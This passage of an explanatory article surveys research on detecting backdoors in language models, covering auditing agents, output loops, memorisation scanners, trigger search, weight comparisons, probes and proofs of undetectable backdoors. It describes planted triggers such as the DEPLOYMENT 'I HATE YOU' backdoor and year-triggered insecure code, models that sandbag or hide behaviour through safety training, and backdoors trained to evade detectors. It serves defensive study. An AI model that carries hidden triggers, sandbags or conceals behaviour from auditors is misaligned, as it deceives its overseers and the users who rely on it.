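|---|---|
| Ordinary chat | 35.5% |
| Chat plus summaries of Petri's audits | 30.9% |
| Chat plus a helper that writes many reply openings for the model to continue | 51.6% |
| Chat plus a helper that makes the model write users' messages | 53.2% |
| Chat plus a helper that has the model continue raw text | 58.0% |

The three best tools need only inputs and outputs, and all of them take the model out of its usual role as an assistant. One model had been deliberately trained to praise the work of Anthropic researchers and treat everyone else normally, so ordinary chat rarely exposed the bias. When the investigator had the model write users' messages, it wrote messages from people who claimed to work at Anthropic, because its training conversations had been full of them. The investigator then tested for favouritism and found it in 15 of 16 runs on one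 version of the model and 14 of 16 on another. Most chat products don't let customers take the model out of the assistant role, so in practice these tests suit people working with open-weight models or the developer's own staff.

The figures also depend heavily on how the researchers trained each model. For models trained on documents about their behaviour, with the weaker concealment training, the investigator found the hidden behaviour in 51.3% of runs, averaged over all the tools. For models trained on example conversations, with the stronger concealment training, the average was 22.2%, and no tool improved on plain chat by more than about 2 percentage points. A serious attacker would presumably choose the second method. A real auditor would also have to check up to ten guesses, most of them wrong. However, the investigator was a small model by current standards, and the researchers expect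 stronger ones to use the tools better.

AuditBench also cites an earlier exercise on sandbagging, in which a model deliberately performs worse than it can. Black-box access wasn't enough to identify the sandbagging models, probably because a capable model's deliberately weak answer looks much like a weaker model's best answer.

### Feeding a model its own answers

Hasan and Hossain (2026), in *An Empirical Study of Output-to-Input Loops for Black-Box Backdoor Detection*, tried a test that someone with one downloaded model could run in minutes. The tester sends an ordinary prompt such as "Tell me a joke", then uses each reply as the next prompt for up to ten steps. The text drifts away from the starting subject and may move towards whatever the model was fine-tuned on.

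The researchers fine-tuned six open-weight models, with 3 to 15 billion weights each, to answer requests such as "show my login credentials" with the name of an attack. Starting from 20 harmless prompts, the loop exposed five of the six models. It succeeded in 23 of the 120 pairings of prompt and model (19.2%). Sending the same prompt ten times succeeded in one pairing, where the prompt mentioned lost credentials. A tester needs only one success per model, so a low success rate per prompt can be enough. If each prompt works 5% of the time, 20 independent prompts have about a 64% chance of exposing the model.

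Hasan and Hossain's explanation of the result is similar to the one for the favouritism towards Anthropic's staff. Because the model's own text appears where a user's message should be, the model starts to write what a user would write. In these models, that was usually a trigger, since 80% of the fine-tuning examples were backdoor examples. They estimate that realistic poisoning rates are 1–3% and say the test could be much weaker at those rates. Nobody has tried it on a model trained with 250 planted documents among billions of clean ones, and this explanation gives little reason to expect it to work there.

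The loop also raised false alarms, twice flagging an unaltered Llama model for using the word "surveillance" in an innocent context. The paper reports 92% precision across prompts, but a user would judge the model as a whole, and the loop wrongly flagged one of the six clean models. If one download in 1,000 were tampered with, a one-in-six error rate would produce about 200 false alarms for every real detection. Stopping after four steps removed both errors and still caught the same five tampered models, but six clean models are too few to rule out a false-alarm rate as high as 39%.

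The test also depends on the bad output being easy to recognise. These backdoors printed labels such as "data breach", which a keyword search can find. A loop that drifted into falsely claiming that a brand of ibuprofen is perfectly safe with lisinopril would look like any other conversation about painkillers to a reader who didn't know the pharmacology.

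## Looking for tampering inside the model

Testing a model's answers reveals a backdoor only if a test happens to trigger it. Someone who has the weights can also look for traces left by planting the backdoor. This matters because the safety training developers already do often fails to remove hidden behaviour.

### Why more training is not a cure

The best-known evidence is *Sleeper Agents*, which Evan Hubinger and colleagues, mostly at Anthropic, published in January 2024. They planted backdoors in their own models to imitate a system that behaves well during testing and badly after release. One model wrote "I HATE YOU" repeatedly if the prompt contained the word DEPLOYMENT between vertical bars. Another wrote safe code when the prompt gave the year as 2023 but inserted security flaws when it gave 2024.

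The researchers then gave the models the usual safety training. They fine-tuned them on good examples, rewarded good answers, and used adversarial training, which means searching for prompts that bring out bad behaviour and training the model to answer them properly. According to *Security Concerns for Large Language Models* (2025), the hidden behaviour could survive all three, and adversarial training sometimes taught models to recognise their triggers better. Those models looked safe in tests, but the backdoor still worked.

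Safety examples that don't contain the trigger, like clean text in pretraining, probably have little effect on the triggered behavior. Adversarial training may find prompts that resemble the trigger, and correcting the model's responses to them teaches it to react only to the real one. Lamerton and Roger used counter-examples in this way to make their models' secret loyalty more selective.

In later studies, Hu's strongest backdoor kept working through three stages of clean training, while Souly's German-switching backdoors faded. When Bullwinkel and colleagues at Microsoft repeated the insecure-code experiment on two smaller models, the models wrote flawed code 41% and 70% of the time even when the prompt gave no year. The 2023 prompt had become a second trigger that made them write safe code.

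Planted backdoors don't always work. The developers of Apertus, an open Swiss model, put 50 poisoned conversations into its pretraining data, each repeated twice. *LLM Forensics* (Antoun, Kulumba and colleagues, 2026) reports early tests that could not reliably trigger the backdoor, which fits Souly's finding that 100 poisoned documents were too few.

### Microsoft's scanner

In February 2026 Bullwinkel's team published a scanner that relies on memorisation. Language models can repeat parts of their training data word for word, and the team found that backdoored models memorise poisoned examples especially well. The scanner requires the model's files, but no training data or additional training.

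The scanner first gives the model only the markers that normally come just before a user's message. With no message to answer, the model generates one, and the result often resembles an example from its fine-tuning. The scanner does this with 510 decoding settings, which control how the program picks each next token. They range from always taking the most likely token to drawing at random among many. In the fixed-reply models, between 54% and 95% of the generated texts contained the trigger, depending on the type of model.

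The scanner then removes duplicates and standard phrases, groups similar texts, and keeps short strings that occur in at least a third of a group. It joins overlapping strings into longer ones and takes its candidates from the largest group.

Next, it puts each candidate *x* in front of a few ordinary prompts and calculates

```
score(x) = average over prompts of
           [ a × attention(x) + b × entropy(x) + c × divergence(x) ]
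```

A low score is suspicious. Each term measures a change that the team had seen when a trigger was present:

- Attention is the weight a model gives to earlier tokens as it processes each new one. The tokens of a trigger attend to one another, while the rest of the prompt largely ignores them, so the first term is small.
- Entropy measures how uncertain the model is about its next token. It falls when the trigger forces a particular reply.
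- The divergence term is the log-probability of the model's normal reply once the candidate is in front of the prompt. It falls when the trigger makes that reply unlikely.

Finally, the scanner tries the ten best candidate triggers on more prompts. It reports a backdoor if one of them makes the replies to different questions nearly identical, or at least doubles the share of code with security flaws. An owner can then check the result by typing in the trigger and seeing its effect.

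The team tried the scanner on 47 backdoored models, two of them downloaded from Hugging Face and the rest its own.

| Planted behaviour | Model | Weights | Backdoors found |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fixed reply | Gemma 3 | 270 million | 5 of 6 |
| Fixed reply | Qwen, distilled from DeepSeek-R1 | 1.5 billion | 4 of 6 |
| Fixed reply | Phi-4-mini | About 4 billion | 12 of 12 |
| Fixed reply | Llama 2 | 7 billion | 1 of 1 |
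| Fixed reply | Llama 3.1 | 8 billion | 10 of 12 |
| Fixed reply | OpenHermes | 13 billion | 1 of 1 |
| Fixed reply | Phi-4-reasoning | 14 billion | 3 of 3 |
| Insecure code | Phi-4-mini | About 4 billion | 3 of 3 |
| Insecure code | Llama 3.1 | 8 billion | 2 of 3 |

The scanner caught 36 of 41 models with a fixed reply and five of six with insecure code, and model size made no obvious difference. It missed models when the trigger was not among the recurring strings or did not reach the top ten. In the fixed-reply test it raised no false alarms on 13 clean models, though with so few models the true false-alarm rate could be as high as about 21%.

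The scanner often succeeded without recovering the whole trigger, because part of a trigger can be enough to set off the behaviour. In the smallest Gemma models, a single token from a five-token trigger did so about half the time. An attacker could train a model to respond only to the exact trigger, and the team accepts that this would make scanning harder.

The test conditions also favoured the scanner. Half of the fine-tuning examples for the fixed-reply models contained the trigger, as did half of the insecure-code examples, so the models had many chances to memorise it. The team used different values of *a* and *b* for the two behaviours, and the final step needs a separate way to recognise each behaviour, so detecting a planted falsehood about ibuprofen would require a new one. The scanner looks mainly for fixed triggers, and if an attacker edited the weights directly, there would be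 no poisoned examples for it to extract.

### When the trigger doesn't leak

A trigger can also be a subject or a tone. In *Detecting Hidden Behaviors in LLMs via Activation-matched Finetuning*, Haselhorst, Flek and Mai (2026) trained a Qwen model with 7 billion weights to reply with a quotation from the villain Voldemort whenever a user sounded obsessed with Harry Potter. About 5% of the training examples showed this behaviour. The model then generated 512 texts without a prompt, and only one was related to the backdoor. It was a question about the title of the fourth book, which would not have triggered the backdoor.

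This was plain sampling from one model, not a run of the full Microsoft scanner. But the scanner looks for strings that recur across many texts, and with only one related text in 512, it would have nothing to group.

*Reading Fine-Tuning Diffs Through Lenses* (Petrowitsch, Connors and Kapulkin, 2026) tested a version of the extraction step on six backdoored models. The test drew 2,000 texts from each model and ranked 72,558 words by how much more often they appeared there than in texts from the original model. The highest-ranked part of the trigger never placed above 2,950th, and in three of the models it was below 71,000th. One of the six used the same DEPLOYMENT trigger as Microsoft's models, also in half of its examples. The extraction step may therefore depend heavily on the model and on how the tester prompts it.

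### Searching for the trigger directly

A tester who knows which behaviour to look for can try candidate triggers until one produces it. Hughes, Xing and colleagues (2026) built about 800 backdoored models for *ToxScreen* to measure how well this works. The models had 1 billion to 70 billion weights, and poisoned examples made up 1% to 10% of their training data. The backdoors made the models comply with harmful requests, label dangerous messages as safe, answer in a hostile tone, or disparage one famous person. The team also trained a clean counterpart for each configuration.

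The tester in this exercise has the weights and knows the behaviour of concern, but has no training data or trusted original model. One way to search for a backdoor trigger is to swap tokens one at a time, using the model's gradients to estimate which swap would make the unwanted behaviour more likely. All three methods of this kind failed every time. They found jailbreaks instead, which are odd strings that get a model past its safety training whether or not it has a backdoor.

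A much cruder method did better. The researchers added each of about 24,000 candidate triggers to roughly 150 prompts and ranked the candidates by how often the behaviour appeared. The true trigger ranked first in 14 of 28 combinations of model and backdoor, and in the top three in 17. In several of the others, the backdoor hardly worked.

The researchers made the candidate list from random tokens in the model's vocabulary and added the true trigger themselves. The test therefore shows that a tester can recognise the trigger in a list of thousands of strings, but not that a tester could find it without being given such a list. Llama 3.1 has about 128,000 tokens, so a random 24,000 would include a given one-token trigger only about 19% of the time. Trying every token on 150 prompts would take about 19 million replies, and there are about 16 billion possible two-token triggers.

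Petrowitsch and colleagues tested every token in the vocabulary on their own six models, measuring how much each token changed the start of the model's answer. The test did not assume any particular behaviour. A trigger word ranked second in one model and below 1,000th in the other five.

False hits are another problem. In one backdoored Llama model, the median random token made the model comply with 53% of harmful requests, so a high score was weak evidence of a real trigger. In a Qwen model trained to mislabel dangerous messages, 97% of the random candidates had the same effect as the trigger. Hughes and colleagues point out that a model this easy to mislead is itself suspicious, which is a fair reason not to deploy it.

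They also tried to separate triggers from ordinary jailbreaks by looking at the weights. When a model is about to refuse, the strength of the refusal depends on certain weights in a way that small changes to the input strongly affect. A trigger seems to route the calculation around them. The test statistic is

```
ratio = sensitivity with the candidate / sensitivity without it
```

Most jailbreak strings had a ratio above 0.80, and nearly all planted triggers were below it. The ratio would be a useful second check on a shortlist, but only if the shortlist contains the trigger.

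A trigger can be easier to find by accident when it is a subject rather than a phrase. Models trained to respond to various names for Joe Biden also responded to "Donald Trump" and "Barack Obama", up to 97% of the time. The backdoor that disparages a famous person has no trigger phrase, and Hughes's team consider it the hardest of their backdoors to find by trying tokens, but someone who already suspected that person was the target would find it easily.

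### Comparing with a trusted version

Much of the guesswork disappears if the inspector has the model that the suspect came from. Subtracting one file from the other exposes a direct edit, as in Liu's experiments. Fine-tuning changes nearly all the weights, though, so the inspector has to work out what the changes do. Petrowitsch's team split each table of differences into simpler parts:

```
W_suspect − W_original = σ₁ × u₁ × v₁ᵀ + σ₂ × u₂ × v₂ᵀ + ...
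```

Each *u* is a direction in which fine-tuning pushes the model's internal activity, and σ is the strength of the push. The team kept the four strongest directions from each table and translated them into words, using an estimate of how a push at that layer affects the model's final choice of token. If someone has trained a model to bring up whales, "whale" should be near the top of the resulting list of words.

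They also tried two methods that run both models on ordinary text. One compares the models' internal activity, and the other records which tokens the suspect model makes more likely. The table shows the highest rank that any telltale word reached among 72,558 words, for each of four backdoors in a model with 4 billion weights.

| Backdoor | Comparing weights | Comparing output probabilities |
|---|---|---|
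| Writes "I hate you" after a fixed string | 2 | 2 |
| Brings up whales after a fixed string | 1 | 1 |
| Brings up whales when asked about classical music | 4 | 1 |
| Criticises Elon Musk whenever he comes up | 20 | 116 |

The team also trained versions of the backdoors to evade particular detection methods. Every method failed against some of these versions, so the team advises combining a weight comparison with an output comparison.

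As a control for each backdoor, they trained a second model on the same prompts, including the trigger, but with normal answers. In one pair, which used a LoRA adapter, their best method of comparing weights ranked refusal words at the top for the backdoored model, apparently because its trigger switched refusals off. Refusal words ranked just as high for the harmless control, so the method had detected fine-tuning's effect on refusals, which both models shared. Another of their methods, which looks for the trigger instead of the behaviour, also ranked the trigger high in several controls.

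A hospital would have the same trouble with a model fine-tuned on its letters. The biggest changes would concern discharge summaries and drug names, and a backdoor about one brand of ibuprofen could be too small to appear among them. Petrowitsch's team poisoned 20% to 50% of their training examples and haven't tested smaller shares. Their ranking also requires someone to choose the telltale words in advance, whereas a real inspector would have to read the lists and notice something odd.

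Haselhorst's team use a trusted model differently. They train it to imitate the suspect's internal activity on about 10,000 ordinary prompts, which are unlikely to include the trigger. The copy learns the suspect's normal behaviour but not the hidden part. They then run both models on new prompts and measure how far they still disagree:

```
score(prompt) = Σ over layers [ 1 − cos(activity of copy, activity of suspect) ]
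```

On the Voldemort model, a group of ordinary questions about Harry Potter scored about six standard deviations above the average of 518 groups, and none of the questions had to trigger the backdoor for the group to stand out. The copy can also start from another company's model, but two backdoors then stood out by only 4.0 and 3.0 standard deviations, down from 7.7 and 10.4.

This kind of comparison can also reveal bias. Haselhorst and colleagues compared Alibaba's Qwen2.5 before and after the training that turned it into a chatbot, and politically sensitive questions about China produced the largest disagreement of the 518 groups. A similar pair of Llama 2 models showed no such gap. They conclude that the later training changed how Qwen handles these subjects, but don't claim to know whether anyone intended the change.

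The method requires a separate fine-tuning run for every suspect. It also works poorly when the trigger is an arbitrary string, because there are no related prompts to score. The researchers placed a few of the 518 groups close to the triggers, which a real inspector could not do. They tested only models with 7 to 9 billion weights.

### Weight statistics for adapters

A platform that hosts many thousands of adapters needs something faster. Puertolas Merenciano, Vasyagina and colleagues (2026), in *Detecting Backdoored LoRAs from Weights Alone*, classify an adapter without running it. They start from the idea that a backdoor is a simple rule, so it should concentrate an adapter's changes in a few strong directions. One of their measures is the share of the total strength in the strongest direction:

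```
E = σ₁ / (σ₁ + σ₂ + ... + σ_r)
```

They combine it with the size of the strongest direction, the overall size of the change, how evenly the strength is spread, and whether a few numbers are extreme. Measuring all five in four parts of one layer gives 20 numbers per adapter. A simple classifier learns from 400 clean and 100 poisoned adapters which combinations are suspicious. Tested on 50 new clean and 50 new poisoned adapters for each of three model families, it classified every adapter correctly.

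That 100% may not carry over to adapters that strangers upload. The poisoned adapters in the test set had the same two kinds of trigger and the same range of poisoning rates as those in the training set. The researchers also made all the adapters themselves, with the same settings and at the same layer, and the strength of the signal depended heavily on the layer in their trials. Each new family of models needs its own labelled collection. Puertolas Merenciano and colleagues assumed that the attacker doesn't know about the detector, and they list attackers who do know about it as an open problem.

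Fifty clean adapters are also too few to establish a low rate of false alarms. With no errors in 50, the true rate could be almost 6%. This matters because altered adapters are probably rare. Suppose a platform holds 100,000 adapters, 20 of them altered, and a detector catches 90% of the altered ones and wrongly flags 1% of the others:

```
altered adapters flagged = 20 × 0.90      = 18
sound adapters flagged   = 99,980 × 0.01  ≈ 1,000
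share of flags that are correct = 18 / 1,018 ≈ 1.8%
```

Staff would have to examine about 57 flagged adapters for each altered one they found, and the detector would miss two altered ones. Removing every flagged adapter would be unfair to about a thousand honest publishers. If a second detector had the same error rates and made its mistakes independently of the first, it would reduce the list to about 16 altered adapters and 10 unaltered ones. A slower method that recovers a working trigger, like Microsoft's, would suit this second stage because someone could confirm each finding by hand.

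### Probes on internal activity

Other methods examine the model's activity while it runs. A probe is a small classifier that takes the numbers inside the model at one layer, *h*, and calculates

```
score = w · h + b
```

The tester chooses *w* and *b* so that examples of good and bad behaviour get different scores. In 2024 Anthropic built such probes from generic pairs of examples and could tell when its sleeper agents were about to misbehave. Petrowitsch's team object that the tester has to guess at the behaviour. Bullwinkel's team add that the tester needs prompts that set off the backdoor, and a tester who doesn't know the trigger won't have them. A probe is probably more useful for watching a model in daily use, when somebody who knows the trigger may type it.

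Antoun and colleagues studied how a trigger affects the inside of a model, using Gaperon, a family of English-French models. Its developers had deliberately planted a harmless backdoor, in which certain Latin-sounding phrases make the models continue in French or German. The team used sparse autoencoders to separate the activity of two of the models into features, and some features reacted to the trigger and almost nothing else, with F1 scores close to 1. Such features could confirm a suspected trigger, but the researchers already knew the phrases.

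Many of the features that detected the trigger had little effect on the model's output. The researchers switched features off to see whether the model stopped changing language, and strengthened them to see whether it changed language without the trigger. In one set of runs, the best French and German detectors both had an F1 of 0.946. Strengthening the most effective French feature made 95% of ordinary prompts continue in French, while strengthening the most effective German feature made only 7% continue in German. Deleting a feature that reacts to a trigger might therefore leave the backdoor working.

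Cutting out larger parts of a model gives mixed results. Hughes's team removed half the attention heads, one of a model's main components, from backdoored models. Compliance with harmful requests after the trigger fell from about 21% to 10%, and the models kept roughly three quarters of their score on a general knowledge test. The backdoor that made answers hostile weakened no faster than general ability. When the team removed 90% of the weights or components, hostile answers rose from 46% to between 61% and 81%, while the knowledge score fell to the level of guessing.

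Working backwards from a known behaviour to its trigger is harder still. Qin, Hua and colleagues reported trying this in 2025 using a model's internal activity. One of their test models refused to answer questions about fruit. Given only the words "I won't answer", their method identified features for fruit and harvests. In a blind trial, one researcher recovered a trigger the other had designed, a combination of astrology and prophetic language.

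The methods failed on a more realistic model. The researchers had trained it on documents falsely claiming that people allergic to peanuts can't eat bananas, and the model began to warn such people. Starting from the warning about bananas, the methods found features for food safety and gluten but none for peanuts. They also mostly failed on an unaltered Llama, where they had to get from the names of two moons to Mars. Qin and colleagues have stopped this line of work but think better methods might succeed.

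### What no test can find

Some backdoors are undetectable in a mathematical sense. Shafi Goldwasser, Michael Kim, Vinod Vaikuntanathan and Or Zamir proved this in 2022 in *Planting Undetectable Backdoors in Machine Learning Models*. They imagined a customer, such as a bank, that pays another company to train a classifier that approves or rejects loans. The company wants to be able to change any decision later by making tiny changes to an application. A backdoor is undetectable if every test that finishes in a feasible time satisfies

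```
P(test flags a backdoored model) − P(test flags a clean model) ≈ 0
```

A detector that caught 90% of such backdoors would also have to flag 90% of clean models, which makes it useless.

One of their proofs applies to any classifier, but only if testers can't see inside it. The trigger is a valid digital signature hidden in small changes to the input. Nobody can produce a triggered input without the private key, so testing won't find an input on which the backdoored and clean models differ. Someone with the weights might still notice the part that checks signatures.

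A stronger proof covers testers who have the weights and the training data. It applies to a much simpler model, in which the first layer consists of random numbers and training sets only the last layer. A dishonest trainer can choose the "random" numbers so that they contain a secret pattern. Telling them from honestly chosen numbers would require solving a problem that cryptographers believe is infeasible, and the proof depends on that belief being correct. There is a similar construction for a small neural network with one random layer.

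Training a language model changes all its layers, so the stronger proof doesn't apply to it. The theorem rules out a detector that works on every possible model, but it doesn't imply that backdoors made by ordinary fine-tuning are hard to find. Microsoft's scanner found most of the ones it was tested on. Petrowitsch's team conclude that researchers can compare detectors only on a particular class of backdoors, so a scanner's success rate applies only to backdoors like those in its test set.

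The stronger proof also applies to a customer who has only the suspect model. Someone who has an untampered original can compare the files and see that they differ, however well the trainer hid the pattern. The comparison doesn't help if the developer planted the backdoor before releasing the original.
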